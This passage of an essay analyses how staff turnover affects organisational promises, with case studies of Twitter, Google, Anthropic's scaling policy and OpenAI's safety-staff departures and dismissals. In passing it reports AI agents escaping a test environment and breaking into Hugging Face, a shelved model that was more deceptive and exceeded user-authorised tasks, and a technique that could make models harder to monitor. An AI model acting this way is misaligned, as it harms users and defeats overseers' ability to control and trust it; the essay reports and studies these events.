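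But the money also attracts people with no objection to the new policy. Someone who already planned to leave in the spring has good reason to take six months' pay and leave in the autumn instead. At 13% turnover a year, the average among Baron and colleagues' firms, nearly 7% of staff would leave within six months anyway. Coinbase's 5% is below that and Automattic's 8.4% is only a little above it, so people who would soon have left anyway might account for most of the departures at both. They could not plausibly account for the third of staff who left Basecamp. To estimate how many people left because they disagreed, a researcher could check whether resignations fell below their usual rate in the months after the offer.

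Staying doesn't prove agreement either. An employee may need the firm's health insurance or a work visa, or may expect to be out of work longer than the payment would last.

In Hirschman's terms, a firm that makes such an offer pays employees to exit, which reduces voice. He noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile for much the same reason. The effect on a commitment depends on which employees the firm pays to leave. If the camera firm wanted to keep its promise, it could offer six months' pay to the salesmen who complained about lost orders. If it had decided to supply armies, it could make the same offer to the employees most likely to object, who would then leave sooner than they would have by themselves.

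### Departures that lead to others

Employees deciding whether to leave also notice who else is leaving. The organisational researchers David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter looked for this effect in three fast-food restaurants, where most of the staff were teenagers and turnover was high. In *The Snowball Effect* (1986), they mapped who communicated with whom and then recorded who quit. Departures clustered among people who had similar positions in the communication network.

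One departure may lead to another because it shows colleagues that better jobs exist, or because work is less pleasant without a friend. If a firm has broken a promise and someone who believed in it leaves, fewer people remain to argue for it, so the other believers have less hope of success and less reason to stay. But departures can also cluster when people don't influence each other. Two cooks on the same shift have the same unpleasant manager and may hear about the same vacancy, so both might quit even if they had never spoken.

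If departures do influence one another, a small number can grow into a large one. Suppose that, on average, every two resignations lead to one more. If ten people leave for their own reasons, another five follow, then two or three more, until about 20 have gone. If every five resignations led to four more, the total would be 50. The last people to leave might have stayed if the first ten had, so 50 resignations don't necessarily mean that 50 people independently decided the firm had gone wrong. Many of Basecamp's employees announced their departures on Twitter on the same day, and those who announced later could see which colleagues had already gone.

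Departures can also make the remaining staff happier. *When Friends Leave* (Krackhardt and Porter, 1985), an earlier study, also of fast-food restaurants, found that the closer employees had been to colleagues who quit, the more satisfied and committed they became. They may have justified staying by persuading themselves that the job was a good one. Or the friends who left may have been the ones who complained about it, in which case the restaurant lost some of its critics and seemed a better place to work.

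Departures can also give ambitious colleagues a reason to stay. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis found some evidence that when senior posts became vacant after an election, officials just below them stayed longer, apparently in the hope of promotion. If the camera firm's head of sales resigned over the first military order, one clerk might resign too, while another might stay and apply for the job.

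## Which commitments depend on who works there?

A clerk who stays at the camera firm hoping for promotion may not care who buys the cameras, but could still keep some of the firm's promises. Which promises the clerk would keep depends on who would find out about a breach and what they could do about it.

Suppose the firm has promised not to export to countries under an arms embargo, to publish the name of every customer who buys more than ten cameras, and to investigate any buyer who seems suspicious. Breaking the embargo is a crime, and customs officers can inspect shipments, so even a clerk with no objection to the sale has good reason to refuse it. No law requires the firm to publish its customer list, but a journalist would notice if it stopped appearing. Only people inside the firm know how thoroughly a clerk investigated a suspicious buyer.

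An outside penalty can give an indifferent employee a reason to keep a promise, so commitments enforced by law or contract should be the least vulnerable to staff changes. Rules that outsiders can check should be more vulnerable, and commitments that depend on judgements only insiders make should be the most vulnerable. Many promises combine these types. The embargo is law, but a clerk still has to guess where a trading company will resell the cameras.

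Contracts and public rules protect a promise less than they seem to. If the firm's contracts forbid customers to pass cameras on to an army, the firm can still choose not to enforce the clause. Outsiders who can see a breach may be unable to punish it. If the firm stopped publishing its customer list and no customer minded, it would lose nothing.

A public rule mainly changes how a promise ends. Managers have to drop a public promise openly, whereas without a public rule, clerks can gradually stop checking buyers without anyone deciding that they should. Turnover among ordinary staff should therefore matter most for promises that can lapse unnoticed. Whether a public promise lasts should depend more on what the firm's leaders want and how much trouble the staff can cause them.

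### Norms without believers

A clerk can see whether the colleague at the next desk telephones a doubtful buyer, even though outsiders can't. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, argue that being seen by colleagues is enough to make people keep, and even enforce, rules they don't believe in.

As in Van den Steen's earlier model, people who depend on a colleague's decisions prefer someone who shares their beliefs. But they can't see beliefs directly, so a clerk who thinks the telephone calls are a waste of time can pass for a believer by making them. Believers also disapprove of colleagues who skip the calls, and others can see who disapproves. The sceptical clerk therefore has a reason to scold a newcomer for not calling.

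A norm of this kind can outlast the people who started it. As staff come and go, those who remain lose track of who believed in the calls and who only went along. Even a clerk who knows that all the believers have left may not be sure that the others know it, and may keep calling to be safe. In principle, everyone could enforce a rule that nobody supports, though Li and Van den Steen think this extreme case is unlikely in practice.

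So the share of believers in a growing firm could fall by half without any change in how clerks treat buyers. The clerks' behaviour might then change all at once. Li and Van den Steen expect a norm to need a critical mass of people whom others *take* to be believers, and suggest this helps explain why cultures sometimes change suddenly. Suppose a new head of sales praises a clerk for closing an order without a call, and nobody objects. The other sceptics learn that they are in the majority, and the calls could stop within a week even though nobody has resigned.

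People should also follow norms more when the organisation is attractive, because being pushed out would be a greater loss, and when complying is easy. Norms that people follow without believing in them arise mostly when colleagues depend on each other moderately. If they don't depend on each other at all, nobody cares what the others do. If they depend on each other heavily, people who disagree find the organisation so unpleasant that they don't mind being pushed out, so they ignore the norm and leave, and only believers remain.

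A norm might keep clerks making telephone calls for years, because a call takes little effort. But a firm still needs employees who believe in a commitment when keeping it means turning down the largest order of the year. It also needs them when a technician travels alone to install the cameras and finds soldiers waiting, because a norm does not restrain someone when no colleague will know what happens next.

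This argument is mainly theoretical. Li and Van den Steen illustrate it with a simple model, which they acknowledge does not prove every step. They find support in Srivastava and colleagues' study of emails, where the company tended to force out people who never adopted their colleagues' writing style. But writing like one's colleagues is one of the least demanding norms a company can have.

### Twitter's moderators

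Real firms supply examples of every combination of staff who stayed or left and promises that held or failed:

| | Promise weakened or dropped | Promise kept, or restraint shown |
|---|---|---|
| Many likely believers had left | Twitter's moderation, Google's weapons pledge | OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Leading believers had stayed | Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's limits on military use |

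These are well-known cases, chosen because they differ. They illustrate how a change of staff might or might not matter, but not how often it does. To estimate that, a researcher would need a full list of promises made by similar firms, including the dull ones that firms kept and nobody wrote about.

Twitter comes closest to the prediction about insiders' judgement. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Its rules still prohibited hateful conduct, but it was losing many of the people who decided which posts broke them. In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, demanded figures. X Corp.'s answers showed that it had cut trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide and the moderators it employed directly by 52%, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Watchdog Slams Elon Musk-Owned X (Twitter) For Axing Safety Team*. The number of safety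 engineers had fallen by 80%.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Key Findings Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) adds that X Corp.'s public policy staff fell from 15 to 4 in the Asia-Pacific region and from 3 to 0 in Australia. The company had no full-time staff who worked only on hateful conduct. It also told the regulator that it was taking 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages.

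X's written rule survived while its enforcement got slower, as one would expect of a promise that depends on insiders. But the figures showing that X lost staff don't show that belief in the rule declined. A team with half as many moderators will respond more slowly even if everyone who remains cares deeply. The new owner also wanted looser moderation, which may explain both the departures and the weaker enforcement. According to Regan (2024), in *eSafety Commissioner*, X reinstated more than 6,100 banned Australian accounts, including 194 it had previously suspended for hateful conduct. In the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, blamed the combination of staff cuts and reinstatements, calling it "a perfect storm".

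Musk also made a promise that anyone could check but nobody could enforce in court. On 28 October 2022 he tweeted that Twitter would form a content moderation council and would not make major content decisions or reinstate accounts until it had met. Three weeks later Twitter broke this promise by reinstating Donald Trump's account without any such council, and in December it disbanded its existing Trust and Safety Council.

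### Google's weapons pledge

Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons began with pressure from its staff. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google was developing AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included the pledge. Google removed it in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

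By then much of the workforce was new. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 98,771 employees at the end of 2018 and 183,323 at the end of 2024 in its annual reports. Even if nobody had left, only 54% of the 2024 staff could have been there in 2018. If 7% had left each year, as at the oil company Bretz and Dreher studied, the share would be about 35%. At 13% a year, the average among the Silicon Valley firms Baron and colleagues studied, it would be 23%.

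Staff turnover may not explain why Google dropped the pledge its employees had demanded. Pichai, who made the pledge, was still chief executive when the company abandoned it, and employees were still protesting. *Time* magazine reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter in May 2024 asking it to end its work for military organisations. The 4,000 signatures of 2018 had also come from about 5% of Google's staff. The comparison is rough because DeepMind is only one part of Google, but employees' willingness to protest may have changed less than the response of management, which gave up the Maven contract in 2018 but kept Google's military customers in 2024.

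The pledge also shows that a promise can belong to more than one category. Anyone could read it, and newspapers noticed within hours when Google removed it. But while it was in force, outsiders could not easily tell whether Google was keeping it, because someone inside the company had to decide whether a given piece of military software counted as a weapon.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Staff departures are a poor explanation for Anthropic giving up a promise, because the people who made it were still in charge at the time.

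In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, and set precautions for each level. It committed to stop building more capable models, or to delay releasing them, if it became able to build a model before it could take the matching precautions. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

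The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen it substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But Anthropic added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was more permissive. If a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

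Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made this reasoning central. The company now separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promised to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could greatly speed up AI research:

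- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither applies in the case that worried people most in 2023, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified, in its history of the policy's versions, that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

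Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it was hard to use the results to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the precautions for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

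The seven founders had left OpenAI as a group, mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, former employees told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. All seven were still leading the company in November 2026, as The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) notes. Founders were also involved in revising the policy. Under its rules, the chief executive, who was the founder Dario Amodei, proposes changes with the official responsible for the policy, and the board approves them. Another founder, Jared Kaplan, defended the change to *Time*, saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

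Anthropic grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to about 3,000 by May 2026, according to Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic*, so at least nine in ten of the staff around the founders had joined when the promise was already a few months old. Five people who had worked there or knew the company well told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision. A workforce of early believers might have resisted the revision more, but the newcomers did not make the decision to revise the promise.

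A simpler explanation is that the founders valued the purpose of the promise more than the promise itself. They may have wanted to prevent catastrophe as much in 2026 as in 2023 but come to think that pausing alone would not help. Competition also gave them a strong financial reason to reach that conclusion, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered. Either way, hiring people who care about safety does not guarantee that they will keep a particular promise about it.

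### Was it a broken promise?

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The employee conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", so that it could not back out later. A critic who replied to the post said that staff had created this impression by stating more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments.

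The defence is largely right about the text, since Anthropic followed its procedure for making changes. But a commitment is useful to others only if it holds when the firm would benefit from breaking it, and competition is the most likely reason Anthropic would benefit from breaking this one. Employees who described the policy as binding probably believed it, so an outsider who asked them would have been misinformed.

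The revision also made the rest of the policy depend more on judgment. Early versions contained requirements precise enough that a breach was clear. After the first year, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late. Version 3.0 relies more on whether there is a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as one. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy judge most of these arguments, so the policy now depends more on who holds those two posts.

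Some changes make Anthropic's commitments less dependent on who works there. The company must publish regular reports on risk, and outside experts must review them in some circumstances. Since April 2026 a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Employees can read the unredacted reports and could object if the public version hid something important, but that still depends on whether they are willing to.

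Part of the original policy has become law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says these laws have begun to require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company whose entire safety staff resigned would still have to publish its framework, but no law backed the promise to pause.

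### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same year, under the same founders, Anthropic kept another promise at considerable cost. Its contracts did not allow the American military to use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to remove these restrictions, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

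Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

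The restrictions stayed in place because Anthropic's leaders chose to keep them. They were in a contract, but they bound the customer, and the customer wanted them gone, so Anthropic could have dropped them without any legal penalty. The government was punishing the company for keeping its word.

The same people led Anthropic throughout, so a change of leadership cannot explain why one promise survived and the other did not. Anthropic argued that if it paused, less careful developers would carry on. The same argument could apply to military work, because the Pentagon could buy models from someone else. Perhaps the founders saw a difference between failing to prevent a harm and taking part in it. Many participants in an experiment by Florian Schneider and colleagues seem to have felt this way when they refused a harmful job even though somebody else would do it.

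Money may also have played a part. A pause could last indefinitely and might let rivals overtake the company, whereas the loss of military business was limited. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November, so it could evidently afford the loss. Its leaders may also have expected employees to leave or lose motivation if they gave in. In that case the staff would have protected the promise without doing anything, as the believing engineers do in Besley and Ghatak's model.

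### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI had lost many of its early safety researchers by 2026, including Brundage and most of the colleagues who had once reassured him. It nevertheless shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

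A change of staff should affect this kind of decision most, because insiders ran the tests and judged the results. The newer staff may have cared as much as those who left. A formal standard may also have made the decision easier, since it is harder to release a model that has failed a test than one that only worries someone. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

But the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would keep a promise when breaking it would be profitable. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so releasing this one might have been bad for business anyway. The delay was also short, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and whose only failing was that it endangered other people. If OpenAI released such a model after a lenient reading of the results, outsiders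 might never hear about it, so the cases of restraint they see are not a representative sample of the company's decisions.

### When staff oppose the safeguard

Employees do not always defend a firm's safeguards. In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its legal duty was to the organisation's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. When it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members, over 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone.

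The employees gave reasons related to the mission. They wrote that the board had put their work at risk, had offered no evidence for its allegations, and had told executives that letting OpenAI collapse might be consistent with its mission. The board did not say it had dismissed Altman over any particular safety decision. Someone who cared deeply about safe AI could have signed because they believed that the board was incompetent and that the researchers would do more good together.

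Critics pointed out that the staff also had a lot of money at stake. Many held shares in OpenAI, and a pending share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that employees had been led to think the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that some were afraid to oppose him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter against it.

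Both accounts could be true of different people. Signing the letter was also the sort of act that Li and Van den Steen describe, since it was easy and colleagues could see who had done it. Once most employees had signed, a missing name would have stood out, so employees with doubts had good reason to sign. Because there was no secret ballot, the 700 signatures give only an upper limit on how many employees wanted the board to go.

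## What is known about safety-staff departures from AI developers?

*Safety staff* are the employees of an AI developer whose main work is preventing harm from its models. They may study alignment, test models for dangerous abilities, or write release policies. They often judge doubtful cases that nobody outside the company sees. Developers don't publish lists of the safety staff who leave, so the known cases come mostly from farewell posts, interviews and leaked memos. These sources are more likely to cover senior people and people with a complaint than a junior tester who leaves for personal reasons.

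### OpenAI from 2020 to 2025

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with six former colleagues the next year. Former employees attributed the split to worries about safety. Amodei put it more mildly in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. On either account they left over a disagreement, and they started a firm because no existing one suited them better.

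In 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, which Lawfare points out is a large share for a company whose main expense is computing. The team's two leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately.

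Only Leike explained his exit as a protest. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. Two weeks later he joined Anthropic. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally, which turned out to be a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Later accounts have blurred this difference. For example, The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists Sutskever beside Leike among insiders who had already raised the alarm.

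Departures can also look more sudden than they were. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in mid-May, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, that four prominent safety-focused people had left OpenAI in about a week. The four exits were spread over three months. Two of the four, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned in February and April respectively, but their departures became widely known at about the same time as the others.

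OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers that April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety and security for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said that OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for giving the board a memo about weak security, and that a manager had cited the memo as a reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal.

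### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI and resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In August 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and now had about 16. He thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people giving up one by one.

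This figure, the best known for safety staff at any developer, is one former employee's estimate. Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, so he probably relied partly on what friends told him. AGI safety is also only part of what safety staff do. Fortune describes it as work to prevent a future AGI from posing a catastrophic danger, which excludes, for example, work to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice.

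The publicly known departures are enough to account for the fall from 30 to 16. The magazine named ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders and the two dismissed researchers makes 14. The exact match may be a coincidence, since Kokotajlo may not have counted the same people. If OpenAI hired anyone for this work in the meantime, more than 14 people must have left that work.

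The people on the list also left for different reasons. Schulman went to Anthropic that August and wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on technical work. He added that he wasn't leaving for lack of support, because OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment research. He left Anthropic six months later. Several others on the list also joined Anthropic, so a rival gained some of the staff OpenAI lost.

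### Changes of post and later exits

Some safety staff changed jobs without leaving their company. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Its first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, moved to research on AI reasoning in mid-2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later gave up the role too, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A count of resignations would not include these moves, although the team lost its leader each time.

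Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024. By then he led a team that studied how the company and society should prepare for powerful AI, as Meyer (2024) describes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. He wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and wrote that he could "be more effective externally". He also thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. His resignation was partly a disagreement and partly a career choice, because a policy researcher outside the company can advise governments without seeming to speak for an employer.

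OpenAI broke up Miles Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, when he left. His colleague Rosie Campbell resigned soon afterwards and gave both events as reasons, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Her resignation is a clear example of one departure leading to another, an effect that Krackhardt and Porter looked for in fast-food restaurants. She had lost both her team and a colleague she worked with, and a researcher might want to separate those two motives.

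### OpenAI in 2026

Andrea Vallone led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic, where she again worked on alignment, in a team under Leike.

In July OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems for two years. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke may have left because of the merger, or OpenAI may have used his departure as an opportunity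 to merge the organisations.

OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within weeks, OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the work went to senior staff in other teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody seemed to have lost a job. But no single team now considered all the risks together. Calcalist reports that the decision came during a wave of executive departures, as OpenAI prepared to go public.

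OpenAI still acted on its own risk assessments after the reorganisation. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Preparedness had existed to make that kind of judgement.

OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, also left that July. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by 11 August, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*.

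### The October dismissals

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety organisation, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the groups that oversee safety at the company.

All three had worked on sensitive problems. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Both had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang helped lead work on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

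Each gave a different account of what had led to the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied in public that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, the three argue that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its rules as it went along, and that he had tried to follow them.
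- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, he consulted his managers, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

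They also denied being the source of an article in *The Information* on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It didn't disclose the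 specific violations or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear, as well as about motive. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers described rules that were still changing and conduct that had been normal a month earlier. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear rule against sharing confidential documents and no clear rule about how much an investigator may tell an outside auditor. To settle this, an outsider would need to see the policies in force at the time, what each researcher shared, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by other people. After he had left, Achiam said he didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but argued that it mattered a great deal what kind of information these three had supposedly mishandled. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*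 (2026), a Chinese article on the disputes, quotes his comments.

Balesni and Aschenbrenner both said they had removed sensitive details before showing documents to outsiders. Safety researchers may run this risk more often than other staff, because their work involves exchanging information with evaluators, academics and rival companies.

In the letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify restricting METR, and said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The claim about former colleagues is plausible but hard to confirm, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so.

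### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals broke, David Robinson explained in an essay for *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had led the safety team's work on transparency. According to 爱范儿, he had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework (its policy for assessing catastrophic risks) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

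Robinson objected to OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. He wrote that the company had thrived by releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was the escape of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

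A safety staffer who quit OpenAI described his colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thought they were taking too little care because the company was rushing from one launch to the next. If he is right, a developer could employ many people who care about safety and still act carelessly, because its deadlines leave them too little time. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

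Robinson's essay also bears on turnover. After three and a half years, he wrote, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He must have joined around spring 2023, when OpenAI was well known and had several hundred employees. His remark is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on OpenAI's growth.

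### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. He also said he hoped to study poetry. He made some criticism of Anthropic, but didn't name a policy that the company broke or should have changed.

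A more widely read resignation from Anthropic came from someone who wasn't on its safety staff. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving because, he said, both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon had worked on *pre-training*, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A count of safety-staff departures would therefore leave him out, even though he resigned over safety, while including safety researchers who left for unrelated reasons.

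Important Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Coxon's warning and kept their jobs, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hirschman called this choice voice. At OpenAI, too, 394 employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, according to Korbak and colleagues. Counting departures misses these employees, who may share the leavers' worries but have decided to stay.

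Fewer safety researchers have left Google DeepMind in public protest. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, but he was not on DeepMind's safety staff and said that Google had acted responsibly. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a DeepMind team working on alignment, moved to the British government's AI Safety Institute without a public quarrel. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used contracts in Britain that bar some staff from joining a competitor for up to a year while DeepMind continues to pay them. Someone who resigns under such a contract might not appear at a rival until long after deciding to leave.

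CNN reported that three members of a small safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced around the start of 2026 that they were leaving. Press accounts often mention them together with xAI's founders, about half of whom had left by February. An online article called *The Safety Exodus*, for instance, treats the founders' departures as part of a flight of AI's "watchdogs". But the founders had mainly built models and run the company, and founders leave start-ups for many reasons. The departures of the three safety employees are better evidence about safety staff, although the three gave no reasons, so it is hard to tell what their leaving shows.

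### Moves into OpenAI

People have also joined OpenAI to work on safety. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, then led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute (the institute Irving joined, since renamed), and returned to OpenAI in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness.

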